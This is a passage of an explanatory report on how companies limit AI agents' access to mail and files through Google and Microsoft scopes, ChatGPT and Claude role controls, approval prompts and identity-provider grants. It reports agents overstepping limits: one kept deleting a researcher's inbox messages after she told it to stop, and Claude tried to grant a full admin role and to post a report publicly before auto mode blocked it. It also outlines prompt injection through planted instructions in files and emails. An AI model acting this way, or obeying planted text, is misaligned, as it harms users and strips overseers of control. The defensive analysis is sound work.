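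The predictor combines a language model with a recommendation program like those online shops use. The program finds participants with records similar to the user's and passes its most confident predictions to the language model, which also reads the user's past decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy. Wu and colleagues tested the combination on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, counting only the "always" and "never" answers.

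| Decisions predicted | User's history available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 66.9% |
| All | 1 to 4 questions | 77.7% |
| All | 4 to 16 questions | 85.1% |
| The 26% with the highest confidence | 4 to 16 questions | 94.4% |

About 69% of the decisions in the test were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have scored 69%, slightly more than the predictor scored without any history. With the full history, the predictor still approved 15% of the items that users wanted to withhold. It was also less accurate for cloud drives, the data that matters most here, than for calendars (76% against 92%). Most of its errors on drives were refusals of items that users would have shared, and it refused 31% of those items.

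A more basic problem for an employer is that the predictor learns what each person would choose, and these people overshared. A perfectly accurate predictor would have approved "Allow All" for the Vercel employee, because the employee chose it. Wu and colleagues present the predictor as a proof of concept and would leave uncertain cases to the user.

Users might do better if they wrote rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required eleven of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved eight of the required actions and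 left the other ten actions for the user to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Participants who set their own rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action individually and 54% for those assisted by a model. The rules seldom determined whether an action was allowed, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, whereas the group that decided individually approved 40% of the same seven actions. All three groups reported similar levels of control.

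Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show why people who had written rules became more permissive. The difference between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nobody's real mail or money was at risk, which may have made all three groups careless. Still, even the most careful group allowed two in five overreaching actions.

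Researchers have not yet found a design that avoids these trade-offs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals and found none that fully achieved low user effort, precisely defined rules and deterministic enforcement together. They also tried five commercial agents, which tended either to ask the user for permission constantly or to let a model review actions with little explanation.

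In these studies, people made decisions about their own data. A company's files also belong to colleagues and clients who never see the consent screen, which is another reason for the employer to decide. Google and Microsoft both let an administrator make that decision, but their defaults are quite different.

### Google's settings for each application

In Google Workspace, an administrator can give each outside application one of four settings.

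| Setting | Data the application can request |
|---|---|
| Trusted | All Google Workspace services, including restricted ones |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes that the administrator selects |
| Limited | Only services that the administrator has left unrestricted |
| Blocked | None |

An administrator can mark a whole Google service, such as Calendar, as "Restricted". Applications with the Limited setting then lose access to that service, and users cannot grant them new access. Google also revokes the tokens of applications that users had already connected, unless the administrator has trusted them.

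For Gmail, Drive, Docs and Chat, the administrator can restrict only the high-risk scopes. Gmail's list includes the scopes for reading, composing and sending mail, and even the one that shows headers without message bodies. Drive's list includes the scopes for reading or changing all of a user's files. It omits the narrower scope for files the user selects, so administrators can keep that one available while restricting the rest. The narrower scope suits a request such as "summarise this contract", but it is less useful for "find every contract that expires in March", because the agent cannot search files the user has not selected.

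"Specific Google data" is the most useful setting for an agent. If the account manager's company used Gmail, its administrator could give Claude the scope for reading mail and leave out those that allow sending. An injected instruction then couldn't make the agent send anything through that connection, and a thief with a copy of the token couldn't use it to send mail. This works only if the connector limits its request to the scopes the administrator allowed. If it requests a Google service that its setting does not cover, Google blocks the user, who cannot request an exception from the screen that reports the block.

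An administrator can sort the company's accounts into organizational units, such as departments, and choose these settings separately for each unit. In Google's example, an application is Trusted for the whole company but Blocked for one unit. A company could likewise allow an agent for its sales staff but block it from the legal department's accounts.

However, an exception can remain in place after the reason for it is gone. When an administrator sets a policy for one unit and later sets a different one for the whole company, the unit keeps its original policy. Suppose an agent is marked Trusted for the sales department, and the administrator blocks it company-wide after a breach. The agent would still have access in the sales department until someone changed that department's setting too.

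The default matters most for applications that no administrator has considered. By default, Google lets users sign in to any third-party application, which can then request any of the user's unrestricted data. Under these settings, an employee could grant much the same access as was granted at Vercel, though neither Vercel nor Context.ai has published the settings Vercel used. The administrator can instead allow only applications that request only a name, email address and profile picture, or allow none without prior approval. Employees can then ask for an application, and their requests go to a list for review.

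Reviewing grants after the fact is slower, because details of a newly authorised application usually take 24 to 48 hours to appear in the administrator's console. An application could copy a mailbox in that time. Google trusts most of its own products by default and does not list their scopes in the console, because they may use internal scopes.

### Microsoft's move to administrator consent

Until the summer of 2025, Microsoft's default settings let employees authorize an outside application to read every file they could open. Microsoft (2025) then announced that such requests would need an administrator's approval, and it has since extended the requirement twice.

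| Rollout | Permissions added | Data covered |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | 4 | All files and SharePoint sites the user can open |
| October to November 2025 | 20 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and meetings |
| June to July 2026 | 8 | Contacts, tasks and the user's list of relevant people |

Microsoft announced the second step in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) and the third in May (Microsoft, 2026). Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026) gives the complete list of 36 entries. Four of them cover older routes into a mailbox, such as IMAP and POP, and date from the autumn of 2025.

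The changes apply only to new grants. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* (2025) gives the example of Doodle, a scheduling application that needs to read and write calendars. Employees who had already connected it could keep using it, but new users needed an administrator's approval. An agent that someone connected to her files in early 2025 may likewise still have access, and the new policy will not flag it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access* (2025) recommends running a report on existing grants and reviewing those that individual users made. The new defaults do not affect companies that wrote their own consent policy.

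The list also has gaps. It includes permission to read mail and all the files a user can open, but omits Mail.Send and Files.Read, which covers the files in the user's own OneDrive. Under the policy, users can approve any permission offered to them that is not on the list, so an employee can apparently still let an unknown application send mail in her name.

Microsoft made an exception for six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail, Thunderbird and Spark, so that people could keep setting up their own mail. None of the six is a general agent platform like ChatGPT or Claude. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* page originally limited the exception to four permissions for older mail protocols. By August 2026, the wording covered all the Microsoft Graph and Exchange permissions on the list, according to *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), a record of edits to that page. The same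 edit replaced the programs' ID numbers with what look like placeholders, so an administrator should not copy them into a policy.

Office 365 for IT Pros noticed that the first change stopped users from connecting ChatGPT to SharePoint and OneDrive by themselves. It remarked that a cynic might conclude Microsoft wanted to keep those files for its own Copilot. A more benign explanation is that Microsoft wanted to stop users from granting access carelessly. Doodle's trouble supports this explanation, since a scheduling tool hardly competes with Copilot, and administrators can still approve ChatGPT. Even so, Microsoft sells its own agent platform and sets the default restrictions on its rivals, so a company has reason to check the defaults against its own needs.

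A company can replace the default with policies of its own and assign them to particular users or groups. Each policy has conditions that include certain requests and conditions that exclude others. For example, a policy might include low-risk permissions requested by publishers that Microsoft has verified. If a user has several policies, they combine like this:

```
requests the user may approve = (I₁ − E₁) ∪ (I₂ − E₂) ∪ …
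```

Here I₁ is the set of requests that the first policy includes and E₁ is the set that it excludes. The result is a union, whereas an agent's effective access is an intersection. One policy's approval is enough, so a policy's exclusions limit only what that policy approves. If one policy excludes Mail.Read for the sales team and another includes it for the same team, the team can approve it. Microsoft adds that some users can grant consent by other means, such as owning an application's entry in the directory, so a list of policies does not show everyone who can approve a request.

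### Limiting an application to chosen sites, files or mailboxes

A consent policy controls who can approve a scope, but the approved scope may still cover everything the user can open. Microsoft has narrower permissions for SharePoint, where many companies keep shared documents. One of these, *Sites.Selected*, lets an application access only selected sites on behalf of the signed-in user. An administrator first consents to the permission, and then someone specifies in SharePoint which sites the application may access and what it may do there.

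For the account manager, this could open the client site to her agent and keep the personnel site closed, even if a colleague had shared the personnel site with her. In the notation used earlier, S now holds particular sites as well as types of operation:

```
U = {read client site, read personnel site}   (her rights in SharePoint)
S = {read client site}                        (sites selected for the application)
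U ∩ S = {read client site}
```

*Files.SelectedOperations.Selected* narrows an application's access further, to individual files, and similar permissions cover lists and list items. Access to a folder includes every file in it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). SharePoint treats every file as a list item, so according to Microsoft, an application with the list-item permission can also work on files.

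Inheritance can also widen access unexpectedly. *Granular permissions for working with files, list items and lists*, on michev.info, warns that a permission on a parent site extends to its child sites. If the personnel site sat beneath the client site, selecting the client site would open both.

Search may be a bigger obstacle for agents, which usually have to find a document before they can read it. Without search, an agent would have to go through the folders one by one. Michal Kubis, commenting under a post by Microsoft (2024), reported that Microsoft's search interface did not work with Sites.Selected alone and needed one of the broad file or site permissions. Microsoft may have changed this since, so a company should test search before relying on Sites.Selected.

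Microsoft has no close equivalent of Google's scope for user-selected files. Its *Files.ReadWrite.Selected* permission, still in preview, gives an application several hours' access to a file that the user picks. But it works only with Office 365 file handlers, which are extensions for opening particular types of file. Claude's connector calls Microsoft Graph directly, which developers should not do with this permission.

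Mail permissions are less fine-grained. The delegated permission Mail.Read covers the user's own mailbox, and Mail.Read.Shared adds shared mailboxes the user can open. An administrator can keep an agent out of a shared sales mailbox by approving only Mail.Read. For application-wide access, Exchange administrators can limit an application to a chosen group of mailboxes. Like Gmail's scopes, neither method can allow access to some messages in a mailbox but not others.

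The connector's developer chooses which of these permissions it requests. If a connector requests Files.ReadWrite.All and nothing narrower, an administrator who wants to limit it to selected sites can only refuse it or find another connector.

### Where these limits fall short

Every application must request live data from the service that stores it. If a company moves from ChatGPT to Claude, the service's sharing settings still apply, so a folder that was closed to the account manager remains closed to her new agent. The same checks apply to a gateway, a tool that an employee found last week, and an intruder with a stolen token, and no other layer covers all of these cases.

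Google and Microsoft attach their settings to an application, but an agent platform may be a single application that runs thousands of agents. Suppose the account manager has one agent that summarises mail and another that sends meeting invitations. Both reach Gmail through the same connector, so the administrator must approve sending for both or for neither. Organizational units cannot separate the two agents, because both belong to the same person. OpenAI's own switches for Google and Microsoft data can make some further distinctions, but they work only inside ChatGPT.

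An agent also inherits every mistake in the company's sharing settings. According to Microsoft's *Permissions reference*, Files.Read.All includes files that others have shared with the user. If someone in personnel once accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, it may have done no harm for years because nobody knew it was there. When the account manager asks her agent what senior colleagues earn, the agent searches everything she can open and finds the spreadsheet. The service allows this because the token is genuine and the sharing record gives her access.

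The company can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to selected sites, which keeps it away from sites whose sharing settings nobody has checked. A gateway or agent platform could also block the personnel site. But the account manager, and any application outside those limits, can still open the spreadsheet until someone corrects its sharing settings in the data service.

Correct sharing settings can still produce a leak when several people use one agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is entitled to see salaries, but most members of the channel are not. If U₁ to Uₙ are the rights of the n people in the channel, the agent should use only what they have in common:

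```
U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ
```

OAuth has no standard way for an agent to request only the data that everyone who will read its answer is allowed to see. A token represents one person. If an agent uses an officer's token to request salaries, the data service checks the officer's rights and returns the salaries. The request doesn't identify the other people who will read the answer.

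## Limits set in the agent platform

An agent platform has information that no data service receives: which of an employee's agents is running, what she asked it to do, and which tool the model has picked. It can therefore set different limits for two of her agents, which Google's and Microsoft's settings can't do. These limits work only inside the platform, and the platform's vendor also writes the code that enforces them.

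### ChatGPT's controls

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes several controls, and a request has to pass all of them. The first is role access, which lets an administrator on the Enterprise and Edu plans choose which roles may use each app, such as Gmail or SharePoint. On the cheaper Business plan, an app is on for everyone or for no one.

For most apps, the administrator can also switch individual read and write actions on or off. She decides in advance whether ChatGPT should enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read, or none. For apps without these switches, she can only allow or refuse the whole app. Another setting determines when ChatGPT asks the user before acting.

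Two controls limit which accounts employees can connect. With "Manage domains", the administrator lists the email domains that staff may connect, which keeps an employee from attaching her private Gmail to the company's workspace. With the other control, OpenAI can stop an employee from connecting her work account to her personal ChatGPT. An Enterprise customer has to ask OpenAI's support staff to turn this on. It covers a fixed list of apps, including Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook and SharePoint, and does not affect existing connections. It would not have prevented the grant at Vercel, which involved a different company's product.

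The last control excludes content. Several of its settings rely on sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to documents and messages in Microsoft 365.

| App | What an administrator can allow or exclude | What the control does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Whole shared drives; all personal "My Drive" files | Single folders, files, users, groups or Drive labels |
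| SharePoint | Site collections; files with chosen labels | Unlabelled files in an allowed site collection |
| Microsoft Teams | Whole teams; teams with chosen labels | One-to-one, group and meeting chats |
| Outlook Email | Messages with chosen labels | Labels on files attached to a message |

The Google Drive control is the coarsest. Suppose a shared drive contains project plans and a folder of disciplinary letters. The administrator can block or allow the whole drive, but she can't block only the letters. She also can't block the drive for sales staff while leaving it open to the personnel department. The two departments' access can differ only through the users' own rights at Google.

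An empty list can also either block access or allow it, depending on the setting. In Google Drive, an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive. Clearing the lists for Teams removes the restriction, and an empty list of account domains lets staff connect accounts from any domain. An administrator who clears a list to start again could therefore widen access by accident.

A limit set in the agent platform can be narrower than the permission the data service has granted, as with ChatGPT's SharePoint app. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, live search doesn't support Microsoft's narrower Sites.Selected permission. The company has to approve Sites.Read.All and Files.Read.All, which cover everything the user can open, and then list the permitted site collections in ChatGPT. OpenAI enforces that list, but Microsoft has no record of it, so a thief who copied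 ChatGPT's access token could retrieve files from every site the user can open.

Switching off actions in ChatGPT can reduce the permissions in the token itself. Before an Entra administrator approves ChatGPT's Microsoft permissions, the ChatGPT administrator reviews a list of the permissions each action needs. If she disables every action that needs Mail.Send, she can drop Mail.Send from the request. She has to do this before approval because the Entra administrator can only accept or refuse the whole request on the approval screen, and switching an action off later does not withdraw a permission that Entra has already recorded.

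Synced copies of a company's Google Drive no longer bypass these live controls, because OpenAI has withdrawn this kind of sync. OpenAI used to give administrators a separate list of shared drives to include in the copy or exclude from it.

Employees who build Workspace Agents inside ChatGPT choose which app actions each agent may use and when it asks for approval, within the company's general policies. One person's agents can therefore have different permissions, but employees make decisions that administrators make elsewhere in ChatGPT.

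### Claude's groups and roles

On Claude's Enterprise plan, an administrator sorts staff into groups and assigns custom roles to each group. A role can set each connector, and each tool within a connector, to one of three levels. "Always allow" lets members use a tool without confirming each call, "Needs approval" requires them to confirm every call, and "Blocked" removes the tool from the list the model receives.

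Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives the example of a role that allows the search tool for Jira, a project tracker, and blocks all other Jira tools. If a member with that role asks Claude to create a ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool for that. The account manager's employer could likewise allow her agent to search mail and block the tool that sends it.

A company-wide policy for each tool sets the upper limit for every role, and each member can restrict her own agent further. Anthropic enforces these limits on its servers, so they are the same on the web, the desktop and a phone. If the permissions fail to load, Claude blocks the tools.

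Role limits apply only to members whose account type is "Custom". Members with the standard "User" type can use every connector the company has enabled, subject to the company-wide policy. A role written for the sales department therefore has no effect on members whose type is still "User". Role limits also don't cover connectors that members run on their own computers. Anyone whose role includes full control of "Identity & Access" can edit that role to widen their own access.

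Claude's roles can control access to individual tools, whereas OpenAI describes role settings for whole apps. But Claude's roles are coarser than ChatGPT's in controlling content, because a role that allows file search allows it across everything the user can open. To restrict content, an account owner can use a separate Claude setting to connect the company's Entra directory and choose which sensitivity labels to block.

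### Defaults

Few administrators will review every one of these settings, so the defaults matter. They differ between plans from the same company.

| Product and plan | Access before an administrator changes anything |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Apps on, including the Google Drive app's actions for Docs, Sheets and Slides |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set of apps on in new workspaces; new apps generally off; those Google Drive actions off |
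| Claude Enterprise, roles older than the connector settings | Every connector at "Always allow" |
| Claude Enterprise, new roles | Every connector at "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork on Enterprise | Users approve tools that change data, task by task |
| Claude Pro, Max and Team | In most apps, an automated check reviews actions in place of the user |

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. The automated check, called auto mode, began rolling out to most Claude apps in late October 2026. Anthropic says it will email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default.

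Smaller plans have looser defaults and fewer controls than the plans for large customers. A firm of twenty people on ChatGPT Business starts with its apps turned on and cannot limit them by role, and it probably has no security team.

When Anthropic introduced connector settings, it gave every existing role "Always allow", so nobody lost access that day. This also meant that the new settings did not restrict anyone's access until an administrator edited them.

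### How roles combine

Roles within one platform widen an agent's access, unlike separate layers of control, which narrow it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a person with several roles gets everything that any of those roles grants.

For Claude, put the three levels in order, with "Blocked" lowest and "Always allow" highest. The limit on a tool t is then

```
limit(t) = min( company(t), max( role₁(t), role₂(t), … ) )
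```

where company(t) is the company-wide policy and each role(t) is what one of the member's roles grants. Consider someone who works half the week in finance and half in sales, at a company whose general policy is "Always allow".

| Tool | Finance role | Sales role | Her limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | Always allow | Blocked | Always allow |
| Send email | Blocked | Always allow | Always allow |

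A finance role may let agents read the accounts but send nothing, while a sales role lets them write to clients but not search files. If an employee has both roles, her agent can read the accounts and send messages, a combination neither role was meant to allow. If a file contains a planted instruction to mail the accounts to an outside address, her agent has the tools to obey it, while an agent with only one of the roles does not.

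A stranger's text can now make the agent open the accounts and email them. The user gains no new rights to the files, since she could always have done both steps by hand.

Adding a third, stricter role would not help, because the most permissive setting among a member's roles applies. The administrator could lower the company-wide policy on sending to "Needs approval", but every member of the sales team would then have to confirm every message. It would be better to take this employee out of both groups and write a role for her combined job. Claude's role editor warns when other roles grant a connector at a different level, and a "View effective role" page shows each member's combined permissions and the role that granted each one.

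ChatGPT has the same rule, and its roles can also grant access unintentionally. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, many permissions in a role can be "On", "Off" or "Default", and "Default" takes the workspace's general setting. Suppose the workspace makes the Outlook plugin available, the finance role turns it off, and a general staff role leaves it at "Default". A member with both roles keeps the plugin, although nobody chose to give it to the finance department.

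Each vendor makes an exception for some restrictions, which apply even when another role allows the feature. In ChatGPT, a "Lockdown Mode" role can restrict web search, agent mode and some app behaviour in this way. In Claude, a restriction on the mobile apps applies if any of a member's roles contains it. A general "deny" that overrides other roles, like the absolute prohibitions in Agentao, would have prevented the problem in the finance and sales example. Claude offers such a deny for connectors, but only for the whole company.

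### Approval prompts

Both platforms can allow an action, block it, or hold it until the user answers a prompt. Telling the model to ask first is less reliable. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

ChatGPT can be set to ask before every action, ask only before changes, or approve "low-risk" actions by itself. For some individual apps, an administrator can also allow all actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, deleting a file and changing how a file is shared among the actions that may need more review. A company that chooses the low-risk setting lets OpenAI decide which actions are low-risk. The setting names have also changed since July, when OpenAI offered "Any changes" and "Important actions".

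How much an approval prompt protects users depends on whether they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

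Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through six that they had refused. If the testers had also reviewed the commands the classifier let through, the two together would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone.

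Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and the article gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks safe commands. The test also used programming commands, which may be harder to judge than an email to a named person.

Smaller independent studies had similar results. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three reported reading prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working on files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Participants in Yan's experiment also approved many of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

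Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because prompts often leave out what a person would need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script, where approval covers whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information may not be in the action itself. If ChatGPT asks the account manager whether to send a summary to Alice, the recipient and the text may both look fine even though the agent took a figure from a confidential file three steps earlier.

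People often reply that companies should keep approval prompts but use them rarely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, and suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be disagreements about how to do the work rather than about security, but they do show that people read the plans before they answer.

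Agent platforms can show fewer prompts without granting wider permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets the user approve a bounded set of actions, such as sending mail only to addresses at one company. Participants granted these limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user who approves the same kind of Notion update every time asks for a standing approval that covers only selected pages.

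*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) surveyed approval designs and concluded that judging the risk of each action and asking the user only about the dangerous ones was the only approach that promised both security and few interruptions. It found no product that did this. Auto mode comes close, because it blocks risky actions and Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user.

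A sensible rule for the account manager would let the agent search mail and write to existing clients freely, but require it to ask before writing to a new outside address. The administrator settings for connectors in ChatGPT and Claude cannot express this rule because they treat sending as one action. The company has to choose whether the agent asks for approval for every message, for none, or when the vendor judges it risky to send without asking.

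### The Copilot labelling fault

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, administrators can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to keep mail and files with a given sensitivity label out of Copilot's answers. In early 2026, this type of rule failed for two mail folders.

Customers reported on January 21 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled as confidential. In an advisory dated February 3, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Its author then tested the rule against using labelled messages with one about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, so even a working rule may reveal that a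 message exists.

Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement, which Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* quotes in full. The company said that Copilot could return labelled emails that the user had written, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that it had deployed a fix worldwide for enterprise customers. It did not say in the statement how many customers were affected or when the error began. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads, including text that other people wrote.

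TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's defence true but beside the point, because the customers' rule was about what the AI could process, not what the user could read. Both arguments have merit. The user's rights (U) still held, so the fault did not leak emails between colleagues. But the platform's limit (P) failed, and nothing else enforced the customers' decision for those two folders.

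The rule failed even though it was ordinary code outside the model. A mistake in a deterministic rule produces the same wrong answer every time. Other enforcement points can have bugs too, but this bug was hard to notice because the customers had configured everything correctly, so they would have found nothing wrong by reviewing their settings. They could have found the bug only by testing with a labelled message in each folder. OpenAI recommends a similar test in ChatGPT after every change, using one permitted item and one restricted item.

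Rules based on labels also do not protect sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for such files in Copilot's Cowork feature, with release estimated for January 2027. Until the spring of 2026, Copilot's rules covered Office files in only some storage locations. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a fix starting in mid-April. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, describes long delays before new Copilot rules took effect. By comparison, role changes take up to 5 minutes in ChatGPT and up to 15 in Claude.

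One newer Copilot control addresses prompt injection directly. Asböck (2026) explains in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that administrators can now stop Copilot from using external or untrusted mail. Microsoft leaves the control off by default. Turning it on would stop Copilot from using the stranger's email with the hidden instruction, but if it excluded all external mail, the account manager could no longer get a summary of her clients' emails.

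### How far to rely on the platform

The best argument for setting limits in the platform is that it can compare an action with the request behind it. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action. A cloud provider checking only the user's rights might well have allowed it, because the user may have been entitled to assign that role. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode also blocked.

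In both cases, however, the vendor's classifier made the judgement. For office connectors, an administrator can choose tools, roles and some content, but cannot write a rule about recipients or how a request relates to a task. The platform has the information needed for the kind of rule that ToolFence and Progent enforce, but so far the vendors use most of it themselves.

A company therefore has to decide how far to trust the vendor's judgement, and the vendor has a commercial interest in that decision. Underhill (2026) observes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Copilot's value depends on broad access to a company's data. In its case for auto mode, Anthropic cites the safety figures and also claims that the mode's users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). An agent that stops less often is more useful, which gives customers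 more reason to pay for it.

This doesn't make the safety figures wrong, but some of them need careful reading. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without any of auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. Nearly all the protection in that test came from the models, so it is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Vendors also lose customers when they leak data, so they have a reason to build good controls. But the looser defaults on the cheaper plans suggest that vendors often put convenience first when no security team is checking the settings.

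The practical objection is that every platform needs its own settings. A company that uses ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot would have to block sales staff's agents from personnel files in SharePoint separately on each platform.

- In ChatGPT, it can block the personnel department's site collection, but the documented control has no separate list for each role, so the department's own agents would apparently lose access too.
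- In Claude, it can block the SharePoint search tool for the sales role, which also stops sales agents from finding their own documents.
- In Copilot, it can write a rule for a "Personnel" label, provided that someone has labelled every file.

None of these matches what the company wanted, and an administrator would have to maintain all three. The administrator could instead correct the sharing settings in SharePoint once, and the change would apply to all the platforms. Setting limits in each platform also makes it harder to leave one, because roles written for ChatGPT do not transfer to Claude.

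The platform is still the natural place to remove tools that a role never needs and to give two agents of the same employee different permissions. Platform limits are weak as the only protection for confidential files, because a stolen token or a single coding error can bypass them. A company can avoid some of the duplicated work because both ChatGPT and Claude can copy groups from its identity provider. When an employee moves from sales to finance, the company needs to update only one directory, but it still has to decide separately on each platform what those groups may do.

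## Access granted through the company's identity provider

An identity provider can supply agent platforms with lists of groups, and it can also decide whether an agent gets an access token. Until recently, it often had no part in that decision. Suppose the account manager signs in to both Claude and Asana, a project tracker, through Okta, then connects them by clicking "Allow" on Asana's consent screen. Asana gives the access token straight to Claude, so Okta has no record of the connection and can't cancel it.

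In an example from AI Beat (2026), a company with 500 staff and 12 connectors has 500 × 12 = 6,000 separate consents. When someone leaves, an administrator may have to cancel 12 of them in 12 places. Google's console lists the applications that employees have connected, and Entra records each consent to Microsoft 365 data, so AI Beat's claim that IT staff can see none of the 6,000 is too strong for those two companies' services. Even so, a company with a dozen services has at best a dozen separate lists of consents.

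### From sign-in to access token

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) gives the identity provider a role in access decisions by defining a signed statement that it can issue for one person, one application and one service. The statement is a JWT (JSON Web Token), a short piece of structured data whose digital signature shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The wider arrangement is called Cross App Access. Parecki works for Okta and Campbell for Ping Identity, both identity providers that stand to gain if companies adopt Cross App Access.

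In one of the draft's examples, John Connor, an employee of the fictional company Cyberdyne, has an AI agent that needs a tool run by an outside software company.

1. Connor signs in to the agent platform through Cyberdyne's identity provider. The platform receives an identity token, which states who he is but gives no access to the tool.
2. The platform sends the identity token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant to use the tool on Connor's behalf, with the scopes it wants. The identity provider checks the company's policy and either refuses or signs a grant.
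3. The platform sends the grant to the tool's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
4. The platform calls the tool with the access token, just as it would after an ordinary consent.

Connor sees only the sign-in. Before step 2, the platform reads the tool's published settings to check whether the tool's authorization server accepts such grants. If it doesn't, the platform can use the usual consent screen instead.

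The grant in this example contains the following fields, with addresses shortened and explanations added.

```
iss        idp.cyberdyne-corp.example              issuer: Cyberdyne's identity provider
sub        1997e829-2029-41d4-a716-446655440000    subject: John Connor
aud        authorization-server.saas-tool.example  audience: the server that may accept the grant
client_id  ai-agent-app.example                    client: the agent platform
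resource   api.saas-tool.example                   the tool itself
scope      agent.read agent.write                  what the platform may do there
iat        1984445100                              time of issue, in seconds
exp        1984445160                              expiry, 60 seconds later
```

An authorization server must reject a grant whose audience is a different server, so the tool's maker cannot use Connor's grant to open his files at another service. The server also makes the platform prove its identity and checks that identity against the grant's client field. A thief who copied the grant would therefore also need the platform's credential, and would have only a minute to use them. The access token that the platform receives in exchange for the grant lasts 24 hours in this example.

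The identity provider and the data service can each remove scopes from the request. If R is the set of scopes the platform requests, I the set the identity provider's policy allows, and D the set the data service allows, the token can carry at most

```
S = R ∩ I ∩ D
```

Suppose Claude requests permission to read, edit and delete tasks in a project tracker. If Okta's policy for sales staff forbids deleting and the tracker doesn't let outside agents edit, the token permits only reading. As with any delegated token, Claude can then read only the tasks that the account manager can read herself.

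An identity provider cannot force a data service to grant access, because the data service still issues the token. Atlassian, which makes Jira, says that in its version the identity provider brokers the decision and Atlassian issues its own tokens after checking the grant.

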